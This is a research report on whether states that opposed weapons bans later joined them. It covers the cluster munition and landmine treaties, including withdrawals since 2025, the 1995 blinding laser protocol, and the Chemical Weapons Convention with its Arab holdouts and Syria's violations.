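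American officials gave several reasons for staying out of the treaty. They said that cluster munitions could stop massed troops and vehicles with fewer rounds than other weapons, and that replacing them with large single warheads could do more damage to civilian buildings. They wanted to make the weapons more reliable instead of banning them, and to negotiate in the CCW, which included the main users. They also feared that the treaty could expose allied soldiers to prosecution for joint operations. Article 21 largely addressed this last concern, and the evidence from Lebanon weakened the argument about reliability. The argument about military value is stronger, since the United States and Ukraine both turned to cluster munitions once Russia's invasion became an artillery war.

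Brazil objected to holding talks outside the CCW and argued that the exemption in Article 2 favoured countries rich enough to build advanced munitions. Under the coding rule, the second objection counts as a complaint that the text is unequal, as does India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

States held no recorded vote on the finished cluster munition treaty until 2015, so the table's evidence of early opposition is each state's position on the Oslo declaration, absence from the Dublin talks, and public refusals to join. All eleven states in the table had cluster munitions, and only Japan signed the treaty.

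| State | Evidence of opposition | Objection | Joined | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Obstruction (refused the declaration) | Too strong | 14 July 2009 | |
| Poland | Obstruction (refused the declaration) | Too strong | Holdout | New production, 2025–26 |
| Romania | Obstruction (refused the declaration) | Too strong | Holdout | New production, 2025–26 |
| Finland | Public refusal | Too strong | Holdout | Took part in the Dublin talks |
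| Brazil | Obstruction (boycott) | Too weak or unequal | Holdout | |
| China | Obstruction (boycott) | Too strong | Holdout | New production, 2025–26 |
| India | Obstruction (boycott) | Too strong | Holdout | New production, 2025–26 |
| Israel | Obstruction (boycott) | Too strong | Holdout | New production, 2025–26 |
| Pakistan | Obstruction (boycott) | Too strong | Holdout | |
| Russia | Obstruction (boycott) | Too strong | Holdout | Use in Ukraine; new production, 2025–26 |
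| United States | Obstruction (boycott) | Too strong | Holdout | Voted against the annual UN resolution in 2025 |

Going through the 150 country entries in the 2009 report by Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action would probably turn up more opponents, such as South Korea. A list of current producers can't be used to measure how often opponents join, because states that join have to stop producing and so drop off the list. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the annual monitoring report, names 18 states that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. None is a party, so counting from this list would give a rate of zero even if many former producers had joined.

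The major powers split the same way on both treaties. Britain and France signed each one when it opened and were parties within eighteen months. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, 29 years after the landmine treaty opened and 18 years after the cluster munitions treaty did.

### The exits since 2025

Six withdrawals have taken effect, and Lithuania accounts for two of them.

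| State | Treaty | Became a party | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmines | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments said they were leaving because of the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia is bound by neither treaty, and they argued that they could not safely give up weapons that it uses. Lithuania's exit from the cluster munition treaty was the first by any member, and at least 47 countries condemned it, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Despite the condemnation, ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine treaty the same month. Abramson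 reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret". New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

Of the five states that left the mine ban, only Finland was an early opponent. The three Baltic states had not campaigned against it, and Poland had signed it, so a record limited to early opponents would miss most of the exits. Finland and Poland were the last EU members to join. Both stayed out for as long as they thought they needed mines against Russia, and left when that threat returned. Pressure to join seems to have changed their policy but not their view of the weapon, though the Baltic states joined with less hesitation and also left.

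The treaty's rules may have affected the timing. Since a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is at war, a government that fears an invasion has a reason to leave before one starts.

Ukraine, a party since 2005, was already at war and could not use this route. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for this, and the members declared at the Geneva meeting that it "does not allow the suspension of its operation". At the United Nations' *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) on the annual Landmine Monitor report, a speaker explained that the words "under any circumstances" were included so that the ban applies in wartime, and that the treaty also rules out unilateral exemptions. Ukraine therefore stays listed as "joined", with a note. In practice it behaves more like a state that has left, since the 2026 edition of Landmine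 Monitor found that it had been using mines (Rising, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

No further exit had taken effect by late 2026. The landmine treaty had 166 parties when the International Campaign to Ban Landmines published *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Lebanon's accession and the five withdrawals bring the total to 162, which matches the count by the secretariat of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2026). The secretariat lists 35 states outside the treaty, including the five that left.

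The cluster munition treaty has 112 parties. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) gives 124 "members", which includes 12 states that have signed but not ratified. Membership has nearly stopped growing. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, and the last states to join before it were Nigeria and South Sudan in 2023.

### How far holdouts followed the bans without joining

Some holdouts have followed much of the landmine ban. According to Global Rift, even the major ones largely avoided using the weapon for years. The 2026 Landmine Monitor, as Rising summarises it, found new use by four governments outside the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. All four are among the thirteen holdouts in the table, and the other nine have no recorded use in the period.

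That doesn't prove the norm restrained the nine, because several of them had no war in which mines would have been useful. The American record is better evidence, because the United States fought in Afghanistan and Iraq for most of two decades with no treaty duty to avoid anti-personnel mines, and used them once. But its commanders had little need for defensive minefields in those wars. When India expected an invasion or a large border war with Pakistan in 2001 and 2002, it laid about two million mines. Restraint seems to last until a government sees a serious threat on its own land border, which is also the reason Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave for leaving the treaty.

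Holdouts have followed the cluster munition ban less closely. Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use by any party since negotiators adopted the treaty in May 2008, although cluster munitions were used in May 2026 in the north of Mali, which is a party. Five states outside the treaty used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Investigators could not verify reports of use by Israel or the United States in Iran, by Israel in Lebanon, or by Pakistan in Afghanistan. They found evidence of new production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania, which had refused the Oslo declaration nineteen years earlier.

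The United States has moved away from this ban too. In 2008 the Pentagon said that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia did the same. Handicap International reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 more from Turkey to Ukraine. A Bulgarian company would take part, although Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which forbids helping anyone transfer the weapon.

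Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 42 parties to the cluster munition treaty have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. No party to the cluster munition treaty now reports any left to destroy, though six keep small numbers for training and research.

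## The record on blinding lasers

In January 1995 the United States was the only government at the preparatory talks to oppose any treaty on blinding lasers, but nine months later it helped adopt one. No declared opponent of the landmine or cluster munition bans changed its position so quickly, but blinding lasers were much easier to give up because no army relied on them.

The eye focuses visible or near-infrared laser light on a tiny spot on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense, so a portable laser weapon can blind a person from hundreds of metres away. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and those lasers can injure eyes by accident. Much of the negotiation was about how to ban deliberate blinding without restricting such equipment.

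### Nine years of proposals

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution at an international Red Cross conference that would have declared it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states that wanted such weapons opposed it, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and took part in most of what followed.

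Sweden tried a narrower proposal in 1988. It would have allowed armies to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily, use lasers to find ranges and targets, and blind people incidentally while doing so. It also failed, in Geneva in April and in New York in June.

That September the US Army's chief lawyer signed a legal opinion defending the weapons, which the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* reproduces. The law of war prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but the Army's lawyers argued that blinding did not meet that standard, because bullets and shell fragments also blind soldiers and often kill them. They added that a laser aimed at a tank could lawfully blind a soldier riding on it, so it made no sense to protect another soldier walking ten metres away. They also treated the failure of the Swedish proposals as evidence that the weapons were legal, since nobody would need a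 new rule if the law already prohibited them. On this reasoning, a failed proposal to ban a weapon can strengthen the legal case for it.

Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts, including laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists and lawyers. Experts at one meeting compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited deliberate blinding, but the vast majority favoured a new CCW protocol. But when the ICRC drafted a resolution later in 1991, a few governments were very reluctant and many others showed little interest.

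The campaign against landmines created an opportunity to ban blinding lasers. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), mainly to tighten its rules on mines, and Sweden pressed until the mandate allowed new protocols. In August 1994, 12 of the 13 states that spoke on lasers, including Russia, supported a ban on using them to blind. By January 1995, 25 states supported a protocol.

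### The American reversal of 1995

The Clinton administration argued that a ban would expose American soldiers to war crimes charges whenever an ordinary military laser injured someone's eyes. In May 1995, Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* identified ten American programmes for laser weapons that could blind, most of them unknown to the public and most of Congress. The most advanced, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), was a 42-pound rifle-mounted weapon that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Army wanted about 2,500 of them.

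That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited a portable laser at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. Until then, many officials had thought such weapons were a long way off.

Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and contacts with the ICRC with prompting a high-level Pentagon review. Three members of Congress had already written to the administration supporting a ban, and 51 signed a similar letter on 31 July.

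On 31 August, while the Pentagon was reviewing its policy, the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS prototypes. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them. According to Arkin, in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the announcement ended a 22-year policy.

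Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published that month, warned that Perry's wording seemed designed to protect the LCMS. The Army described the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment, and Perry's term "unenhanced" vision excludes a soldier looking through binoculars. The suspicion was reasonable, but on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme.

### What the other states wanted

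The CCW review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 and could adopt a protocol only by consensus. Britain and France both supported a ban but objected to the January draft, which prohibited using laser beams to blind people "as a method of warfare". Britain said it would have to restrict its normal use of lasers to comply, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Britain and the United States wanted the duty to fall on governments rather than individual soldiers. Germany replied that the conference should worry about victims, not potential war criminals. France also wanted to keep lasers that detect optical instruments.

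China had said only that the conference should concentrate on landmines. After other governments lobbied it, China announced on 26 September that it was ready to negotiate. It then criticised a German compromise as too lenient, because the text would not cover a soldier who blinded someone without orders.

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four others, which Doswald-Beck does not name, refused because a production ban would need inspections and there was no time to negotiate them. On 3 October a small group of the most concerned states settled the disputed wording and presented it as the only possible version. Fifteen states said they would have preferred a stricter text, but none blocked the protocol, which the conference adopted on 13 October.

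### What the protocol bans and what it leaves free

Article 1 bans using laser weapons designed to blind permanently or transferring them to anyone. It applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. The ICRC insisted on spelling this out because France had understood the American phrase "specifically designed" to mean designed only for blinding. Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions against permanent blinding when they use other lasers, including by training their forces. This requirement replaced the January draft's direct ban on blinding people with laser beams, which removed most of the risk of war crimes charges that had worried Britain and the United States.

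The protocol leaves a lot alone:

- States can still develop, make and stockpile blinding lasers, and no inspectors check what they have.
- Lasers for range-finding, targeting and guidance remain legal, and so do weapons that only dazzle. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) complained that the line between dazzling and blinding was still unclear.
- Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment.

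The exemption for optical equipment is the largest gap. A laser aimed at binoculars passes through without damaging them and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that this would be deliberate blinding, which the exemption does not cover, but a government that wanted such a weapon could read the text differently.

The major powers therefore gave up little by agreeing. None had blinding lasers in regular service, although American special forces held a few prototypes, and the protocol did not require anyone to destroy existing weapons. The coding table lists the United States as having given up a future option.

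### When the major powers joined

States join the protocol by notifying the UN that they consent to be bound. There is no separate signature, so the count starts on the day of adoption. The United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* lists 111 parties, including all five major powers.

| State | Position before adoption | Joined | Years after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Supported a ban, objected to the draft | 30 June 1998 | 2.7 |
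| China | Undeclared until September 1995 | 4 November 1998 | 3.1 |
| United Kingdom | Supported a ban, objected to the draft | 11 February 1999 | 3.3 |
| Russia | Supported a ban from August 1994 | 9 September 1999 | 3.9 |
| United States | Opposed any protocol until September 1995 | 21 January 2009 | 13.3 |

India, Israel and Pakistan, which have stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, had joined by the end of 2000.

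The American delay was mostly procedural. President Clinton sent the protocol to the Senate in January 1997 and promised that the United States would follow it in the meantime. The Senate approved the amended landmine protocol from the same package, but it had still not acted on lasers in 2008, the Arms Control Association reported. That April, Bellinger (2008), in *Testimony of John B. Bellinger*, urged senators on behalf of the State Department to approve the laser protocol promptly. The Foreign Relations Committee then recommended approval in *Senate Executive Report 110-22*. The Dutch government's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* reproduces the statement the United States added when it joined, that commanders should be judged only on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This was a safeguard against the war crimes charges the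 United States had feared in 1995.

Some supporters were also slow to join. Of the 25 states that backed a protocol in January 1995, all but Iran have joined, but Poland took almost nine years and Cuba seventeen. A long wait is therefore weak evidence of continuing opposition.

Only the United States clearly qualifies as an early opponent. Britain and France wanted changes to the text, which the coding rules do not count as obstruction, and China took no position. The one opponent later joined, which gives a rate of 100%, but a rate based on one case is almost worthless. If the United States had held to its January position, there would probably have been no protocol and no case to count. The coding table should also note that American policy changed in September 1995, because a forecaster who saw only the 2009 joining date would think the change took more than thirteen years.

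### Why the opposition gave way

Campaigners tend to credit public revulsion for the ban. The ICRC distributed a brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and medical and veterans' associations joined its call for a ban. The letters from Congress and the timing of the Pentagon review suggest that this pressure mattered. But the same conference, under the same consensus rule, failed to agree on landmines, which had far more public attention, so stigma alone was probably not enough.

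Armies used and valued mines, whereas the United States had by some estimates spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers, and a Pentagon official told the *Washington Post* that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. These accounts are stronger evidence than Human Rights Watch's similar conclusion, because that group wanted a ban. But parts of the military disagreed. The Army had just ordered prototypes, and the Marine Corps wanted its own laser weapon.

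Fear that the weapons would spread also played a part. Participants at the ICRC's 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for twenty or thirty years at most. When the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, it described the Vienna talks as a chance to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon. American officials had worried about Soviet blinding lasers since the 1980s, yet the Army had kept developing its own. The Norinco laser probably made the danger seem more immediate.

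Narrow drafting was necessary because the United States made its support conditional on keeping lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optical equipment. But it was not enough, since Sweden's 1988 proposal already exempted range-finding, targeting and incidental blinding and made no progress. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS even though the protocol arguably allowed it.

The low military value of blinding lasers seems to best explain why the United States could drop its opposition, while the Chinese laser and the Human Rights Watch report help explain why it did so in 1995. One case isn't enough to separate these causes with any confidence.

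### The dispute over the precedent

The ICRC counts the protocol banning blinding lasers as only the second time that states banned a weapon before anyone used it in battle, after exploding bullets in 1868. In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged CCW members to ban autonomous weapons preemptively too. It argued that both weapons offend the public conscience, could harm civilians, would spread easily and raise legal questions that a specific treaty could settle. In answer to the fear that a ban on autonomous weapons would hold back civilian robotics, it pointed out that the protocol had not held back useful laser technology.

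Human Rights Watch also said that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. That is probably too strong, since the group's own September 1995 report cited an American military intelligence assessment that lasers had very probably injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, possibly on purpose.

The main reply is that blinding lasers were marginal. Human Rights Watch accepts that they would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare", while autonomous weapons could transform it, and argues that this makes a ban more urgent. That may be right, but greater military value also makes a ban less likely, because governments are less willing to give up the weapon. Autonomous weapons are also a broad class, so negotiators would find it harder to write the narrow exemptions that made the laser protocol acceptable. Human Rights Watch asked CCW members to agree in December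 2016 to negotiate a ban and to finish within one or two years, but they still had no treaty by November 2026.

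## The record on chemical weapons

States gave up little when they banned blinding lasers, but armies already had chemical weapons in service. The United States and the Soviet Union held nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them, and both eventually agreed to destroy all of it. Seven Arab states refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention when it opened in January 1993, and six of them have since joined. Three of the six had chemical weapons. One joined after an invasion, one in exchange for sanctions relief, and one to avoid air strikes. Two of the three hid part of what they had.

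### The Geneva Protocol and the fifty-year American delay

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. It grew out of an American proposal to ban the export of gas for use in war. The United States signed it that year and ratified it in 1975.

The Senate had approved a similar ban in 1922 without a dissenting vote, though that treaty never took effect because France objected to its submarine clauses. The Coolidge administration seems to have expected another easy vote, but opponents now had eighteen months to organise, compared with seven weeks in 1922. The Army's Chemical Warfare Service was fighting to survive in peacetime, and the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups lobbied senators on its behalf. They argued that gas was more humane than shells and that the country had to be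 prepared to use it. The administration had not secured the backing of the War and Navy departments. In December 1926, after a short debate, it saw that it could not win a two-thirds majority and gave up without a vote.

After the Second World War the American objections changed. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *Geneva Protocol*, records that in 1952 the United States refused to renounce any weapon of mass destruction without a disarmament agreement that had effective safeguards. American forces later used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that international law prohibited such chemicals in war. President Nixon sent the protocol back to the Senate in 1970 but maintained that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, and the Foreign Relations Committee refused to approve it on those terms. In December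 1974 the Ford administration kept this legal interpretation but renounced most uses of these chemicals in war as a matter of policy, and the Senate approved the protocol unanimously.

Japan also signed the protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it before the war, and its army used gas in China from 1937. It ratified in May 1970, when it no longer had a chemical arsenal to protect. Its foreign minister told parliament that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

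Japan and the United States both signed at the start, so neither counts as an early opponent, but Japan took 45 years to ratify and the United States 50.

### What the early joiners had accepted

France, the Soviet Union and Britain had all joined the Geneva Protocol by 1930, but they had not accepted a complete ban on chemical weapons. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points to the words "agree to be bound as between themselves". The protocol did not protect states outside it, colonies or insurgent groups, and a member could reply in kind if an enemy used gas first. Many governments, including these three, spelled this out in reservations. In effect they promised other members not to use gas first, and they kept arsenals for retaliation.

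Some members broke even that promise. Italy, a member since 1928, invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Ethiopia joined four days later, and Italy began using gas against the Ethiopians that December. Iraq, which had reserved the right to retaliate, used gas against Iran in the 1980s and sometimes claimed that Iran had done so first. UN investigators found clear evidence against Iraq in 1987, but the Security Council did not pass a resolution condemning the use of chemical weapons until May 1988.

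Most members have since withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, because the later bans on biological and chemical weapons apply in all circumstances. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles. A coding table for the Protocol would need a column for reservations, or it would wrongly show three major powers giving up chemical warfare by 1930.

### Soviet resistance to inspections

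From 1968, negotiators in Geneva worked on a ban on possessing as well as using chemical weapons. They disagreed mainly over inspections. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, written before the talks ended, traces how the Soviet position changed. In 1972 the Soviet bloc proposed a complete ban with no international inspectors. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted routine inspections of the destruction of stockpiles, but not inspections that another state could demand.

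In April 1984 the United States proposed that any treaty member could demand an inspection of another member's government facilities at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union complained that this would expose its state-owned industry to inspection but spare private American companies. The complaint had merit, because the American drafters had written the clause to fit the US Constitution's limits on searches. The United States later extended the clause to private companies that supplied the government.

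In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections on demand, the Christian Science Monitor reported in *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space*. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Soviets had now agreed, contrary to expectations, to all the major inspection provisions in the 1984 American draft treaty.

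The U.S. Army gives some of the credit for the Soviet change of position to its new binary weapons, which carry two less toxic chemicals that mix in flight to form a nerve agent. The programme may have added pressure, but the Army had an interest in saying so, and final assembly of the first binary shells began only in December 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also accepting on-site inspections for nuclear missiles at the time, which suggests that new leadership and a general shift in policy mattered more than anything specific to chemical weapons.

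After the Soviet Union agreed, the United States became less keen on its own proposal. In 1991 it and several allies, worried about their secret sites, backed a weaker version that lets the inspected state negotiate access and cover sensitive equipment. No member asked for such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

### The American wish to keep some weapons

By 1989 the United States was the larger obstacle. It planned to replace about a fifth of its old stockpile with binary weapons. That September President George H. W. Bush made a three-stage offer at the UN, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%*. The United States would cut its stocks by more than 80% if the Soviet Union came down to the same level. It would destroy 98% within eight years of a treaty that the Soviet Union had joined, and the last 2% only when every state capable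 of making chemical weapons had signed.

American officials argued that other states would have less reason to join if the superpowers disarmed first. The Soviet Union refused to make destruction of the last 2% conditional. According to UNIDIR's guide, the two sides' proposals that month "offered nothing new", partly because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the older American weapons. The administration also reportedly considered making binary weapons after the treaty took effect. France had proposed something similar in 1987 and dropped it after almost every other delegation objected. A British minister told Parliament in January 1990 that the United States had not formally proposed any such change to the draft (Hansard 1990).

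The American position then softened in three steps. On 1 June 1990, Bush and Gorbachev signed an accord to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The next month, *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output* (Los Angeles Times) reported that the Pentagon would stop seeking $141 million for binary shells and the Bigeye bomb, which had suffered technical problems. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (13 May 1991), Bush gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying its whole stockpile within ten years of the treaty taking effect.

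Bush gave the Gulf War as a reason, saying it had shown the danger of leaving such weapons in the hands of "unscrupulous regimes". But the United States also had less to lose by then, because it had mothballed the new weapons, and the old ones were expensive to keep and already due for destruction. The 1990 accord never took effect, but negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and the General Assembly endorsed it without a vote.

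Neither superpower counts as an early opponent, because both supported the finished text, so the count again leaves out the most important changes of position. All five major powers signed in January 1993 and were parties by the end of 1997. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States did so in 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. The destruction of these stockpiles is the best evidence in the record that major powers will give up weapons they already have, although both countries had come to see the weapons as a burden.

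### The Senate vote of 1997

The Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States joined. Opponents in Washington wanted a different treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* urged the Senate to demand one modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the proposed treaty, the United States could keep a stockpile to deter Russia, Iraq and North Korea and would be exempt from intrusive inspections.

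On 24 April the Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* shows that all 45 Democrats voted in favour and that Republicans split 29 to 26. President Clinton completed ratification the next day.

Approval came with 28 conditions, which the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* lists. Many only require reports to Congress, but several affect how the treaty works:

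- No samples that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- If a site's owner refuses an inspection on demand, the government must get a criminal search warrant.
- The regular American contribution to the inspectorate cannot exceed $25 million a year, apart from adjustments for inflation, unless Congress agrees.
- The president had to certify that American forces could still use tear gas in some peacekeeping operations, which the Association calls a grey area under the treaty.

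The Senate also removed five conditions that would have blocked ratification. Two would have delayed American membership until Russia and hostile states such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined, much like Bush's rule for the last 2% of the stockpile. If the Senate had kept them, the United States would still be outside the treaty, because North Korea has never joined.

The coding table should record the United States as having joined in 1997, with its conditions listed in the notes. The conditions act as reservations, which the treaty forbids, and they matter more because other governments can cite them when they want to restrict inspectors.

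### The Arab states that stayed away

Arab governments had argued since at least 1989 that they should not give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. The Arab League urged its members not to sign the Convention until Israel joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Algeria, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and others signed within weeks anyway, but seven members held out. Somalia did not sign either, but it had no working government at the time, so it does not count as an opponent.

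All seven have the same objection, an issue outside the treaty. The years run from 13 January 1993, when the Convention opened.

| State | Joined | Years | Cost | What preceded joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 29 Oct 1997 | 4.8 | Nothing | Peace treaty with Israel, 1994 |
| Sudan | 24 May 1999 | 6.4 | Nothing known | American missile strike, August 1998 |
| Libya | 6 Jan 2004 | 11.0 | Weapon | Deal to end sanctions, December 2003 |
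| Lebanon | 20 Nov 2008 | 15.9 | Nothing | End of a domestic political crisis, May 2008 |
| Iraq | 13 Jan 2009 | 16.0 | Weapon (remnants) | American-led invasion, 2003 |
| Syria | 14 Sept 2013 | 20.7 | Weapon | Threat of American air strikes |
| Egypt | Holdout | | Weapon (suspected) | |

Six of the seven early opponents (86%) later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the Arab League had asked for Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel still has not. That suggests their objection was partly a bargaining position. But the 86% includes both states that chose to join and states that had little choice.

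Jordan and Lebanon joined by choice and had no weapons to destroy. Jordan's peace treaty with Israel committed both countries to work towards a region free of weapons of mass destruction, which gave Jordan a reason to drop the Arab League's condition. The link between Lebanon's accession and its domestic politics is inferred only from the dates.

Sudan is harder to classify. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum that it accused of links to nerve gas production. Sudan denied this, and the American evidence later looked weak. Sudan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention nine months after the strike, which allowed it to offer itself for inspection and try to improve relations with Washington.

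Libya's case is the most disputed. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, it announced that it would dismantle its chemical and nuclear programmes. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) describes what Libya would get in return: an end to sanctions and normal relations with the West. Because the announcement came nine months after the invasion of Iraq, some officials attributed the decision to fear. Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who had taken part in earlier secret talks, replied that Libya had offered in 1999 to give up its chemical programme, which suggests that sanctions were the reason. Either way, Libya was under heavy outside pressure.

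Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a government that came to power because of the invasion. UN inspectors had destroyed nearly all of Iraq's chemical weapons in the 1990s, leaving mainly remnants in sealed bunkers.

Two of the seven joined freely, Sudan is doubtful, and three joined under pressure or after a change of regime. No Arab opponent with chemical weapons gave them up without sanctions, invasion or the threat of attack. To estimate how often states change their own minds, a forecaster could treat those three as censored, like holdouts, from the point when outside pressure began to drive their decisions.

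Egypt still says it will not join until Israel accepts the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, so it is not an early opponent, but it has never ratified it. Israeli officials have justified this by citing hostile neighbours that had chemical weapons or had not joined, and analysts say Israel may also fear inspections on demand near its nuclear sites. The officials' argument weakened when Syria joined in 2013, but Israel still did not ratify.

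North Korea never signed the convention and hasn't explained why in any detail. It denies having chemical weapons, while South Korea estimates its stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. It most likely stayed out because joining would require it to declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has and let inspectors in. It doesn't count as an early opponent here because the coding rule requires a public refusal. Including it would lower the share of early opponents that later joined from 86% to 75%.

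### Whether the trade penalties worked

Bush's 1991 statement also proposed that members refuse to trade weapon-related materials with states outside the treaty. The Convention restricts this trade through three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Members cannot trade chemicals on the first list, mostly warfare agents and their immediate ingredients, with outsiders. Since 29 April 2000, the same ban has covered the second list, which contains chemicals with limited commercial uses. Members can still sell outsiders chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in large quantities, if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes.

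The penalties probably had their clearest effect on the United States, which had proposed them. In 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the treaty. It lobbied for approval, whereas in 1926 organised chemists had helped to defeat the Geneva Protocol. Nobody can isolate the effect on the vote, but the association's support made it easier for business-minded Republicans to back the treaty.

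There is little evidence that the penalties led the Arab opponents to join. Only Jordan and Sudan joined before outsiders lost access to chemicals on the second list, and both had other reasons. No opponent joined in the next three and a half years, and the four that joined later did so after political or military events. Israel has a large chemical industry and has accepted the restrictions on outsiders for 26 years. The penalties may be too small, because the chemicals that outsiders need most are on the third list.

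### Syria after joining

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces attacked suburbs of Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent, killing more than 1,400 people according to the United States. The Syrian government blamed rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed a plan with Russia under which Syria would join the Convention and hand over its weapons. The UN Security Council made the plan binding. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken them out of the country by the middle of 2014.

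Syrian forces were already attacking with chlorine that spring. Chlorine has many civilian uses and states need not declare it, but the Convention bans using it as a weapon. A joint panel of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, blamed the government for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then blocked the panel's renewal. OPCW members voted to let the organisation name those responsible itself, and its investigators attributed further attacks to the Syrian air force, including one at Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people.

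The members gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. It failed to comply, and in April 2021 they suspended its voting rights, which they had never done to a member before. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria responded by cooperating even less.

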